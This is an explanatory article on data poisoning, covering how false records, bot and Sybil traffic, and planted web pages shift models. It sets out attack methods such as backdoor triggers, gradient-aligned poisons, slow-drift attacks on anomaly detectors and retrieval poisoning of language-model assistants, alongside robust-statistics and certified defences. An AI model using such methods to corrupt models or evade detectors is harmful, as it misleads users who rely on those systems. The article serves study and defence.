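# Data Poisoning: How False Data and Bot Traffic Steer Predictive Models

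## How a model learns from data that outsiders can write

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or removes training data so that a predictive model learns what the attacker wants. A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past data to estimate an unknown, such as a price, a label, a travel time or the next word of a sentence. The attacker can poison the model without a password, and without touching the program's code, by supplying some of the records the program learns from.

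Input manipulation, which is closely related to data poisoning, is feeding false data to a finished model or analysis. This changes the output but not what the model has learned. People easily confuse the two, partly because within a day one false record can change both a model's output and what it learns.

### A map service that learns from phones

A small map service might predict driving times across a town using the positions that phones with its app report every few seconds. From these reports, it works out that one phone crossed the bridge in four minutes at ten past eight on a wet Tuesday. Each crossing becomes a record with two parts, the circumstances (road, hour, weekday, rain) and the answer (four minutes). Training searches for a rule that predicts the answers from the circumstances with as little error as possible across all the records. The rule contains adjustable numbers,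 called parameters, which the training program keeps changing until the total error, or loss, stops falling. In *Wild Patterns*, their survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) write the loss as L(D, w), where D is the training data and w the parameters. Outsiders cannot set w directly, but they can often influence it by writing part of D.

Suppose the service uses a very simple model that predicts the average of past crossing times. For wet Tuesdays at eight, it has 95 accurate records of four minutes each. If someone adds five false records of forty minutes each, the prediction rises from 4 to 5.8 minutes. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 5 percent. Real travel-time models are more complicated, and some would be little affected by such obvious outliers, but they depend on their data in the same way.

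Roads change, so the service retrains its model every night. It adds the day's crossings, perhaps drops the oldest, and fits the parameters again. This keeps the predictions current, but also gives outsiders a new chance every day to write data that the model trains on.

During the day, the trained model also takes in live readings. If phones on the bridge are moving slowly, the map shows a jam, though the model's parameters haven't changed. Someone who makes phones report slow traffic on an empty bridge is manipulating an input. Drivers turn away, which may be all the attacker wanted, and the map clears once the false reports stop. But the service has logged those reports, and at night it adds the log to the training set. The model then learns from them that the bridge is slow on Tuesdays, so the manipulated input has become poison without further effort from the attacker. Drivers who avoided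 the bridge may add to the effect, because they left no records of real crossings to offset the false ones.

Data can also reach an answer through retrieval. Suppose the service adds a chat assistant that runs on a language model, a predictive model that composes text by estimating one word after another. The model's training ended months ago, so it has no record of this morning's roadworks. When a driver asks about the bridge, the assistant looks up documents (council notices, news sites, forum posts) and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A planted page about a closed bridge can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer* that if a developer later uses the contaminated documents for further training, the false material ends up in the model itself.

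A fairly simple test, at least in principle, is to remove the false data and ask the model the same question again without retraining it. If the answer is now correct, the model had only read the falsehood. If the error remains, the model had probably learned it, though copies of a planted page may survive elsewhere in the index. The system's operators can run this test, but an outsider questioning a commercial chatbot often can't, and may not even know whether an answer came from the model's parameters or from a search it had just run.

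The US standards agency NIST (2025) also draws the line between the training and deployment stages. It uses the term "evasion" for one form of input manipulation, altering the items that a deployed model evaluates.

### Where outsiders can write

Most predictive systems have several openings of this sort, and they don't all lead to the same place.

| Where the outsider writes | In the map example | What the false data reach |
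|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Blog posts about the "always jammed" bridge | The language model's training text, once a crawler copies them |
| User reports | A crawl or an accident that never happened | The live map, then training through the log |
| Ratings and clicks | A hundred one-star reviews of a car park | The ranking of car parks, then training through the log |
| Labels | A hired worker marks photos of open lanes as "blocked" | Training, directly |
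| Sensors | A roadside counter that someone has tampered with | The live map, then training through the log |
| Retrieved documents | A fake council notice | The assistant's answer, and training only if a developer reuses the page |

Public web pages matter so much because the builders of large training sets collect them automatically, from sources nobody has vetted, and keep copies. Hershkovitz explains that Wikipedia releases periodic snapshots of its articles. A false edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers correct the live article, so anyone who trains on that snapshot also trains on the false edit.

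Labels are an easily overlooked way for outsiders to influence a model. Many models learn from examples that paid strangers have sorted by hand. Hershkovitz cites survey research by Ahler and colleagues on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for this kind of work, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers from this that coordinated saboteurs could systematically alter a model even if they made up only 3 to 5 percent of the workers. That may well be right, but the survey figures can't establish it, because they count careless or insincere answers, and careless people don't all err in the same direction.

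Some attackers change a model's parameters directly, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to download. NIST calls this model poisoning. It requires access that a person filing false traffic reports doesn't have.

### What the attacker wants

The least targeted kind of attack aims to do general damage. For example, an attacker could flood the map service with random crossings until its predictions are useless and people delete the app. Security researchers call this an availability attack because users lose a service they relied on.

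A shopkeeper who wants a map to show a traffic jam outside a rival's shop has a narrower aim. The shopkeeper needs to make one prediction wrong without affecting the others, because widespread errors would invite an investigation. Biggio and Roli class this as an integrity violation, in which the system works normally apart from the errors the attacker chose.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker might plant records that make the model predict that a certain road is fast whenever a request contains an unusual vehicle code. Engineers who test the model on ordinary requests see nothing wrong because those requests don't contain the code. The attacker must plant the records and later send the code, and NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training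 data and test data.

Poisoning can also slant how a model interprets facts. An assistant asked why the bridge is slow may always blame the cyclists without stating anything false. Hershkovitz lists systematically favouring particular narratives among the possible effects of poisoning. Such slant is hard to measure because it is easier to recognise than to define. Anyone can check a travel time with a watch, but researchers often score generated text by how closely it matches the attacker's goal, so the result depends on who does the scoring and how.

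### What the attacker knows and controls

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of four items: the training data, the features (which circumstances the model takes into account), the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. Researchers often assume that the attacker knows all four. Hardly anyone outside the company would, but the assumption gives an upper limit on the damage. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and test false records on it, hoping that what works there will also work on the real target. Biggio and Roli doubt that "zero knowledge" attacks are truly zero knowledge. Someone attacking a map service, for example, already knows that it predicts travel times using data from phones.

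An attacker's control over the data is separate from their knowledge. It depends on how many records they can add and whether they can set the answer in each record or only the circumstances. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot set the answers, or labels, and must work entirely through the content. There are also physical limits, since a phone cannot cross a bridge in two seconds. Biggio and Roli gather these restrictions into a set Φ of permitted changes and define the best attack as the member of Φ that maximises A, a score for how well the attack serves the attacker's purpose. A defender can shrink Φ without knowing A, for example by capping reports per phone, which restricts both the shopkeeper and the vandal.

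Φ shrinks again if somebody inspects the data, and attackers respond with data camouflage, making false records resemble honest ones so that filters and analysts keep them. For a bridge that takes four minutes to cross, a false record of six minutes is more believable than one of forty. But five six-minute records raise the average only from 4 to 4.1 minutes, and to reach 5.8 the attacker would need 855 of them against the 95 honest ones. Disguising a false record therefore weakens its effect on an average, so the attacker needs more records. Defenders of large neural networks can't rely on the same tradeoff. Hershkovitz describes attacks on them in which each altered image or text looks normal to a reviewer, and a network with enough capacity can learn a few such examples with little change in its accuracy on ordinary test data.

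When an attack depends on volume, attackers use bots and Sybil attacks. A bot is software that acts as a user by visiting, clicking, posting, rating or answering. Even a bot that isn't hostile, such as a search engine's crawler, misleads any model that counts its visits as human interest. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. One person with many phones can do this without bots, and a single bot with one account isn't a Sybil attack, but bots suit these attacks because software can run a thousand accounts as easily as ten. Sybil attacks distort averages and votes, which treat agreement among many accounts as independent evidence even when one party controls them all.

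### From spam filters to language models

Biggio and Roli date research on this general family of attacks to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. A few well-chosen wording changes got spam past these filters and left it readable. This was input manipulation because it did not teach the filter anything false.

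NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against systems that generate signatures for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers. An attack that Huang and colleagues designed in 2011 shows how poisoning works. It targets SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attackers send messages full of dictionary words, and the filter trains on them as spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) recounts that this raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary. Legitimate mail consists of dictionary words too, so the filter becomes useless.

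Language models share all of these weaknesses and have some of their own. Developers first train them on huge, partly curated collections of web text, then on much smaller sets of example answers, then on the judgments of human raters. Hershkovitz thinks outsiders could influence the model at each stage, and that the smaller sets are easier to influence. Retrieval also exposes language models to the manipulation that search engines have long faced, such as link farms and spam pages created to raise rankings.

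### Four cases in the INSS primer

Hershkovitz wrote the primer for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, which published it in April 2026. The primer's summary ends with the judgment that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". Whether that is true depends a good deal on which evidence one accepts. In a laboratory, researchers can train one model with the false records and one without, and measure the difference exactly, but they also decide how much access the imagined attacker gets. A feasibility study can establish that such access exists. Neither shows that anyone has used that access to poison a model. A real incident does show this, but there is usually no clean second model for comparison. A count of planted web pages measures how much effort somebody has put in.

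The primer's four lead cases come from all of these categories, and Hershkovitz puts them all under a "Real-World" heading. The primer's definition of poisoning also changes. The chapter on definitions describes it as happening during training, but the summary adds the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories", which extends the term to documents that a model only retrieves.

In 2016, Twitter users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse. Hershkovitz attributes this to the bot's live learning, but also reports that Microsoft never disclosed the technical nature of the weakness, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned and how much it was repeating.

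The case description correctly presents the web-dataset case as a feasibility study by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, but the introduction to the same chapter attributes it to "technically sophisticated adversaries". The figures for how much of Wikipedia attackers can poison also differ between chapters. One chapter gives "up to" 6 or 7 percent of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and another gives "at least" 6.5 percent of its English documents. Hershkovitz adds that such attacks create lasting biases or backdoors in models, but gives no measurement of either.

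The summary is more careful than the case description about the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of propaganda sites. According to the summary, the network's material "may later be scraped" into training data, whereas in the case description the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". The evidence given for the stronger claim is a count of links in Wikipedia and the observation that chatbots gave no warning when users asked about related content. The missing warning is equally consistent with a model that trained on the propaganda, one that retrieved it, and one that doesn't issue warnings.

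The remaining case, on drug dosing, is a laboratory study by Jagielski and colleagues of predicted warfarin doses. Hershkovitz correctly labels it controlled research, and no patient received a wrong dose. It is the only one of the four cases for which the primer gives figures on how far a model's predictions moved.

Two of the four "real-world" cases are therefore research, and for the other two the primer doesn't establish what a model learned. Hershkovitz seems at least partly aware of this gap, conceding in the chapter on training data that attacks on the training of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical", but opens the part on defences by calling poisoning "an operational threat". Both statements can be true if people are attempting these attacks but their effect on the language models now in use is still theoretical.

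## What mathematics says about how far false data can move a model

In the bridge example, false records made up a twentieth of the data and were each 36 minutes too high, so the average rose by 1.8 minutes. Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, separates the share of false records from their size. It is now the standard way to think about contaminated data, according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). In symbols,

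P = (1 − ε)P0 + εQ

where P0 is the distribution of honest records, Q is the distribution of false ones, ε is the poisoning rate, and P is the mixture that the learner receives. The attacker may choose any Q. But as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out, Huber's attacker can only add records, and does so without looking at the honest ones.

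### Means and medians

The mean of the mixture differs from the honest mean by the false share ε times the gap between the false and honest averages. The formula doesn't limit this gap, so even a small share of false data can shift the mean by any amount. Suppose 95 drivers report that a trip took 20 minutes and 5 false reports put it at 120. The mean is 25 minutes. If the false reports claimed 1,020 minutes, the mean would be 70. The arithmetic is the same whether a model trains on these reports or a live map averages them.

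The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, is 20 in both cases. The false reports are at the top of the list, and making them larger doesn't change the median. More generally, if all the false reports lie above the median, the half of the reports below it are all honest and make up 0.5/(1 − ε) of the honest total, which is 52.6 percent when ε is 5 percent. If the false reports all lie below it, the same reasoning gives 47.4 percent. So the median stays between about the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the honest data, whatever numbers the attacker invents.

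How many minutes the median can move depends on the honest data. If honest crossing times follow a bell curve, 5 percent false reports can move it by at most about 0.07 standard deviations. But suppose the bridge opens for ships, so that 51 percent of honest crossings take 4 minutes and 49 percent take 15. If false high reports make up 5 percent of the data, the 4-minute crossings fall to just under half of the total, and the median jumps from 4 minutes to 15.

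The protection disappears when false reports reach half of the data, a limit statisticians call the breakdown point. When the honest data follow a bell curve, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a bound on the median's squared error that is proportional to log(1/(1 − 2ε)), where ε is the share of false data. The bound grows without limit as ε approaches one half, but slowly. In the worst case, the median is off by about one standard deviation with 40 percent false data and about two with 49 percent.

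More data doesn't remove the error. Suppose 1,000 people answer whether the bridge was slow, 500 say yes, and the service knows that 50 answers are false. The share of honest people who found it slow could be anywhere from 450 of 950, or 47 percent, if all the false answers were "yes", to 500 of 950, or 53 percent, if they were all "no". A million answers in the same proportions would leave the same range. Diakonikolas and Kane generalize this argument to bell-shaped data. They show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of ε, the fraction of the data that is false, and that the median achieves this in one dimension.

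The median resists false data but uses clean data less efficiently than the mean does. Huber's estimator is a compromise that treats ordinary records as the mean does but limits the influence of distant ones. With the usual cap of 1.345 standard deviations, it is 95 percent as efficient as the mean on clean bell-shaped data. It therefore needs roughly 5 percent more records for the same precision, which seems worthwhile for the added robustness.

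Diakonikolas and Kane mostly assume a stronger attacker than Huber's, one who inspects the honest records and replaces up to a share ε of them. Even an outsider without a password can remove honest records, at least indirectly, as the fake jam on the bridge did by turning drivers away.

### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

Few models are just averages, and for the rest the attacker has to work out what training will do with each false record. Researchers write this as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation. In the notation used earlier, the attacker chooses false records Dp from the permitted set Φ so as to

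maximise A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ Dp, w).

The inner problem is ordinary training on honest and false records together. In the outer problem, the attacker scores the resulting model. If the attacker wants general damage, A can be the model's error on a separate set of honest records, the example given in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025).

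With an average, the inner problem has an exact solution. The mean of the reports minimises the sum of squared differences from them, so an attacker who wants a high prediction files every false report at the highest value Φ allows. If the learner minimises the sum of absolute differences instead, the solution is the median, which the same false reports move only a little. The learner's choice of loss therefore affects how much influence strangers have on the prediction, whether or not anyone intended it to.

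The two-level problem is much harder for large models, because the attacker must retrain the model to see the effect of each change to the false records. Early attacks worked only where the attacker could solve the inner problem exactly, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), which credits Mei and Zhu with proving in 2015 that this approach gives optimal attacks on simple models. For neural networks, attackers use approximations. Back-gradient descent estimates how the trained model would respond to a change in the false records without fully solving the inner problem, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains. Gradient alignment relies on the fact that each record shifts the model's parameters in some direction during training. The attacker adjusts the false records until they shift the parameters in the same direction as a record that explicitly contained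 the attacker's goal. Ordinary training then moves the model towards that goal, even though no record contains it explicitly.

Because of these approximations, the damage measured in an experiment is a lower bound on what false data could do. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe, since a better search might have found more effective records.

The formulation usually also assumes the attacker has the full knowledge described earlier. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), the attacker even knows any defence and can set both the features and the label of each false record, as long as the record is valid. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) lets the attacker alter only the answers in real records, within a total budget. The poisoned regression models still did worse on test data that was not used to design the attack.

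### A false record that fits as well as an honest one

A common way to look for false records is to train the model and see which records fit it badly. A record's residual is the distance between its recorded answer and the model's prediction, and false records should have large residuals. A small regression shows how an attacker can defeat this check.

Suppose the map service predicts delays from rainfall. Let x be the rainfall in millimetres above normal, negative when it is below normal, and let y be the delay in minutes. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, so the slope w is the only value set in training. The service has 100 honest records, 50 with x = 1 and 50 with x = −1, all with no delay, so the best slope is 0.

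The attacker adds ten false records, each showing 10 extra millimetres of rain and a 10-minute delay. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x². The genuine records contribute 0 to the first sum and 100 to the second, and the false ones contribute 1,000 to each. The slope becomes 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, at a poisoning rate of 9 percent.

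For an honest record with x = 1, the model now predicts a delay of 0.91 minutes where there was none, so the residual has a size of 0.91. For a false record, the model predicts 9.09 minutes against a claimed 10, so the residual also has a size of 0.91. All 110 records miss the line by the same amount. The service might notice that its errors have grown overall, but sorting the records by residual size would not show which are false.

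The false records can escape the check because their rainfall values are extreme. A point far out along x pulls the line towards itself and so reduces its own residual, an effect statisticians call leverage. If the service rejects any record with x above 1, ten false records can still produce a slope of 0.91, but only if they list a 10-minute delay in slightly wet weather. Their residuals are then 9.09, ten times those of the honest records, so the check detects them.

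Minimizing absolute instead of squared errors, the regression counterpart of using a median, gives only limited protection. The slope stays at 0 with nine of the original false records but jumps to 1 with eleven. With ten, every slope from 0 to 1 gives the same total error. At a slope of 1, the false records fit perfectly and the genuine ones are each off by one minute, so a service that deletes its worst-fitting records would delete the genuine ones.

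### Conspiracies in many dimensions

A ten-millimetre reading stands out when rainfall is the only feature. When a model uses thousands of features, as many do, false records don't need to be extreme in any of them. Suppose the honest records have d features, each varying independently on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The small deviations add up, so a typical honest record lies about √d from the centre, or about 100 with 10,000 features.

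Diakonikolas and Kane describe an attacker who places the false records at this same distance, all in one direction. Each false record is then no farther from the centre than a typical honest one. But if false records make up 5 percent of the data, they move the mean by 0.05 × 100, or 5 standard deviations. Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem either. Each median is off by only about ε, but across all the features the errors can add up to about ε√d, the same order as the error of the mean. A more elaborate median, due to the statistician John Tukey, keeps the total error near ε. However, it is NP-hard to compute, which in practice means that nobody knows how to compute it exactly in reasonable time when there are many features.

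Researchers found fast methods with a similar guarantee only in 2016, when Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues published one in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* and Lai, Rao and Vempala published another. Neither method tries to identify every false record, because false records scattered in random directions mostly cancel out and do little harm. The harm comes from what Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", a group of records that all shift the estimate in the same direction.

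A conspiracy has to leave a trace in the variance. If a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ in some direction, those records must lie on average at least δ/ε away in that direction, and so they add at least δ²/ε to the variance there. For 5 percent of the data to move the mean by one standard deviation, they must add about 20 to a variance that would otherwise be 1. Standard linear algebra finds the direction with the largest variance without trying them all. If the variance in that direction is normal, the mean is safe to use. If it is too large, the program removes or down-weights the records furthest out in that direction, then tests again. Some honest records go too, but the procedure removes more false ones. (The ten rainfall records would fail this test at once, since they raise the variance of x from 1 to about 9.)

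The remaining error depends on ε and no longer on the number of features. It is on the order of ε√log(1/ε) if extreme honest values are as rare as on a bell curve, and √ε if we know only that the honest data have bounded variance. The method needs plenty of data, a false share below one half, and some knowledge of this kind about the honest data. That knowledge is probably the hardest to get in practice. If 5 percent of the phones on the bridge belong to lorry drivers, whose records differ from everyone else's in the same few ways, the filter may treat those honest records as coordinated false data.

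### Slow drift

A service that checks new records against its current estimate has a different weakness, because an attacker can shift that estimate a little at a time. Suppose all honest records are 20 minutes, and a running average starts there and accepts only records within 5 minutes of its current value. The filter rejects a false record of 120 minutes but accepts one of 25, which raises the average slightly. The filter now accepts records slightly above 25, so the attacker sends one of those, and so on.

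If the false share is small, the average eventually stops rising. When the average is d minutes too high, each false record at the upper edge pulls it up from 5 minutes above, and each honest record pulls it down from d minutes below. If b is the false share among incoming records, the two pulls balance when 5b = d(1 − b), so the average settles 5b/(1 − b) minutes too high. With b at 20 percent, that is 1.25 minutes. At one half, it is 5 minutes, and honest records are only just within the limit. With any larger share, the average passes 25 and the filter starts rejecting honest records as outliers, so they no longer pull the average down.

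| False share | Mean, if false reports are 100 minutes too high | Median, in percentiles of the honest reports | Running average with a 5-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 minutes too high | 47th to 53rd | 0.26 minutes too high |
| 20% | 20 minutes too high | 37.5th to 62.5th | 1.25 minutes too high |
| 40% | 40 minutes too high | 17th to 83rd | 3.33 minutes too high |
| Over 50% | Over 50 minutes too high | No limit | No limit |

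Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the same formula for a method that security systems use to detect attacks on web servers. The program computes the centre of the traffic it has seen and flags any request further from that centre than a fixed radius. An attacker with a malicious request outside the radius sends harmless-looking requests at the edge to drag the centre towards it, until the program accepts it as normal. If the attacker controls a share ν of the traffic, the centre moves on average by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. Substituting a radius of 5 gives the result above.

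Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on real web requests recorded at a German research institute, using twenty types of exploit. One exploit lay 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need to control 15.2 percent of the traffic. The simulated result was close to this prediction: 14 percent failed to move the model's boundary far enough to admit the exploit, and 16 percent succeeded. They put the requirement for exploits in general at 5 to 20 percent, although the twenty in their table need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent.

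The share matters because honest traffic keeps pulling the centre back. If the attacker controls all the incoming data, the effort needed depends on how many records the program keeps. A program that keeps every record gets harder to move as records accumulate, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. With 1,000 initial records, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 false ones. If the program keeps only a fixed window of 1,000 records, the effort grows in proportion to the distance, and the same shift takes 3,000. Programs use a window because traffic changes, and a program that keeps every record can't keep up. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding whichever old record most resembled the new one, hoping to preserve variety. This didn't slow the attacker down, and with many features the attack went faster than it did under simpler rules.

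Kloft and Laskov's proof of the ν/(1 − ν) limit assumes that the program accepts every honest record. But honest records vary, and some fall outside the radius as the centre moves. So Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If false alarms exceed a threshold, the program returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The limit still nearly holds when the threshold is low. However, the safeguard may also give attackers an easy way to stop the program from adapting, if that is all they want.

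### When identities are free

All of these limits assume a fixed share of false data, and most require it to be below one half. A Sybil attacker can choose that share by opening more accounts. The attacker needs εN/(1 − ε) false accounts to reach a share ε against N honest ones. If the map has 1,000 honest users, 53 false accounts give the attacker 5 percent, and 1,001 give a majority, which is enough to move the median to any value.

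Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a network without a central authority to certify identities could stop one participant from posing as many. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work and guard against a faulty one by giving the same task to several. This safeguard fails if those several are really one computer using different identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

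Suppose a network asks every newcomer to solve a hard puzzle. This limits each participant to one identity only if all have about the same computing power, since someone with a hundred times as much can solve a hundred puzzles in the same time. The network must also test everyone at once, or the same machine can solve one puzzle after another under different names.

Majority rules fail here because a thousand accounts with one owner provide only as much evidence as one account would. Using a median instead of a mean doesn't help, and neither does capping reports per account, unless each account takes money or effort to create.

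According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a trusted certifier is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the certifier must also find and revoke stolen identities. Douceur's result concerns whether an attack is possible, not how much it costs. If each false account costs ten dollars, the attack is still possible, but gaining a majority among 1,000 honest users costs about $10,000.

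### Certificates from a vote among models

Voting works better when the defender controls all the models that vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and decide each prediction by a vote among the models. This is a certified defence, which means it comes with a proof that up to a stated number of false records cannot change a given prediction.

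A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each record into a number, assigns each record to exactly one part. Adding or removing a record therefore affects only one model and at most one vote. Suppose there are 250 models, of which 160 vote for answer A and 90 for B. Each vote that switches from A to B narrows the gap of 70 by two. After 34 switches, A still leads by 126 to 124. A thirty-fifth produces a tie, and the outcome then depends on the rule for ties. So 34 false records cannot change the answer, no matter what they contain or how much the attacker knows. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the answer is guaranteed against only 17 alterations.

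The service can use this without a clean copy of the data. It can count the votes of models trained on data that may already contain false records. If no more than 34 of those records are false, the clean data would have given the same answer.

The proof requires the hash to use only the record itself. If the service assigned records to parts in order of arrival, one extra record could move all the later ones to different parts and affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same records always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the records first and fixing the random numbers that training uses. Unlike the variance test, the proof assumes nothing about what honest data look like.

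Dividing the data among models lowers accuracy, because each one trains on only a small part of it. Levine and Feizi measured the loss on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories).

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
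| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 45% | None, since over half the answers are wrong anyway |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on about 20 images each were 93 percent accurate when they voted as a group, though each was right only half the time. Photographs are harder. Splitting the training data into more parts means an attacker has to switch more votes, but it also makes the models weaker and less likely to agree, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs the second effect was stronger. The best of these results covers only nine images in 50,000, or 0.018 percent of the training data.

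The defender can do much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because each model can then use all the images and only the labels need to be split among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89 percent accurate, and for half the test images, 392 false labels could not change the prediction. Restricting what outsiders can write, as with the cap on rainfall, helped more here than adding more voting models.

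Robust estimation can cope with 5 percent of false data, and partition certificates with only a few hundredths of a percent on photographs, but the two guarantee different things. The robust estimate stays close to the true mean, and related methods limit a model's error averaged over many questions. A model can easily stay within such a limit and still contain a backdoor or be wrong about one shop. Levine and Feizi's certificate applies to one particular answer, which is what someone relying on that answer needs. However, it guarantees only that the false data did not change the answer, so it can also certify a mistake that the honest data would have caused.

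A certificate also measures poisoning by the number of records changed, whereas Huber's model uses the share of the data that is false. Laboratory work on language models suggests that the number may be what matters for some backdoors, which makes such a limit more relevant than its size suggests. If the training data is split into k parts, the limit cannot exceed k/2, and each part must be big enough to learn from. If a task takes about 1,000 records to learn, a training set of 50,000 can have 50 useful parts and withstand at most 25 changes, and an attacker can file one more record in about a minute where accounts are free.

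## Laboratory attacks on classifiers, forecasters and recommenders

The results of laboratory experiments on poisoning vary widely. In one test, falsifying half a percent of the labels made a model mistake nearly every truck for a car. In another, a poisoning rate of 20 percent hardly affected the model. Much of the difference depends on which records the percentage is measured against. A model with thousands of records may have only a few dozen that bear on a particular question, and an attacker has to outweigh only those.

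### A dictionary in the spam folder

The dictionary attack on the spam filter SpamBayes dates from at least 2008, three years before the work by Huang and colleagues. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using samples from a public collection of 92,189 emails. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the text of an email but not its headers, and needs to know only what language the victims write in. When the filter is retrained, the attacker's emails are always correctly labelled as spam.

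Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the SpamBayes formula for a word's score is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quarterly" occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. Then 101 spam emails arrive, each containing the whole dictionary. "Quarterly" now occurs in about 2 percent of spam and 0.2 percent of legitimate mail, so its score jumps to 0.91. A commoner word, found in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones, goes from 0.05 to 0.51. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a new message. It files the message as legitimate if the result is 0.15 or less, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

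In one attack on a spam filter, 101 emails, or 1 percent of the training data, made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The emails were built from a list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups. So few emails could have this effect because most words occur in few messages. A standard English dictionary was longer but did less damage, because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in emails.

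The 1 percent figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2 percent of the mail, those in the discussion-group version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail combined, or about 86 percent of all words. Nelson and colleagues note this imbalance. A cap on message length would probably have weakened the attack considerably.

They also tested a narrower attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the rival's name and products. Adding 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 made the filter classify 60 percent of the target messages differently, even though the attacker had guessed only 30 percent of their words. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16 percent of the inbox, but it is 6 percent.) With 100 emails and half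 the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. These figures are rough because there were only twenty target messages. A defence that caught every dictionary email could not distinguish the emails used in this narrower attack from ordinary spam.

### Wrong labels

Unlike the spam attacker, someone who controls the labels can reverse them. Price (2019), in *Analysis of the Impact of Poisoned Data within Twitter Classification Models*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, tried this on programs that detect Twitter bots. The data were a public collection of accounts labeled as human or as one of three kinds of bot. The models used ten features of each account, including how many tweets it had posted and liked. Price copied between 1 and 20 percent of the accounts at random, reversed the labels on the copies and added them to the data.

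According to the thesis, this reduced accuracy "by up to twenty percent". The clean models were 93 to 98 percent accurate and the worst poisoned ones about 75 percent, so the figure means roughly twenty percentage points. The change looks more serious as an error rate, which rose from between 2 and 7 percent to about 25 percent for the worst models. Price, Nõmm and Priisalu (2019) repeat the twenty percent figure in the published version.

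Price doesn't make clear whether the mislabelled copies were kept out of the test set. If a fifth of the accounts had mislabelled copies and those copies were in the test set, a perfect detector would score only 83 percent. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from wrong labels in the test set rather than from what the models learned.

A more recent experiment gives some reason to suspect this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), reversing 20 percent of the labels on MNIST's handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. On a similar collection of clothing pictures, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between categories, did worst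 at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, not 20, so chance differences between runs probably affect the results too.

The random forest's result isn't surprising if the false labels are spread evenly. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, correct labels still outnumber false ones four to one among similar pictures, so a model that in effect follows the majority label of those pictures should usually be right. In Price's tests, too, the most resistant model was the one that copies the majority label of the most similar accounts, and the most sensitive was a linear model.

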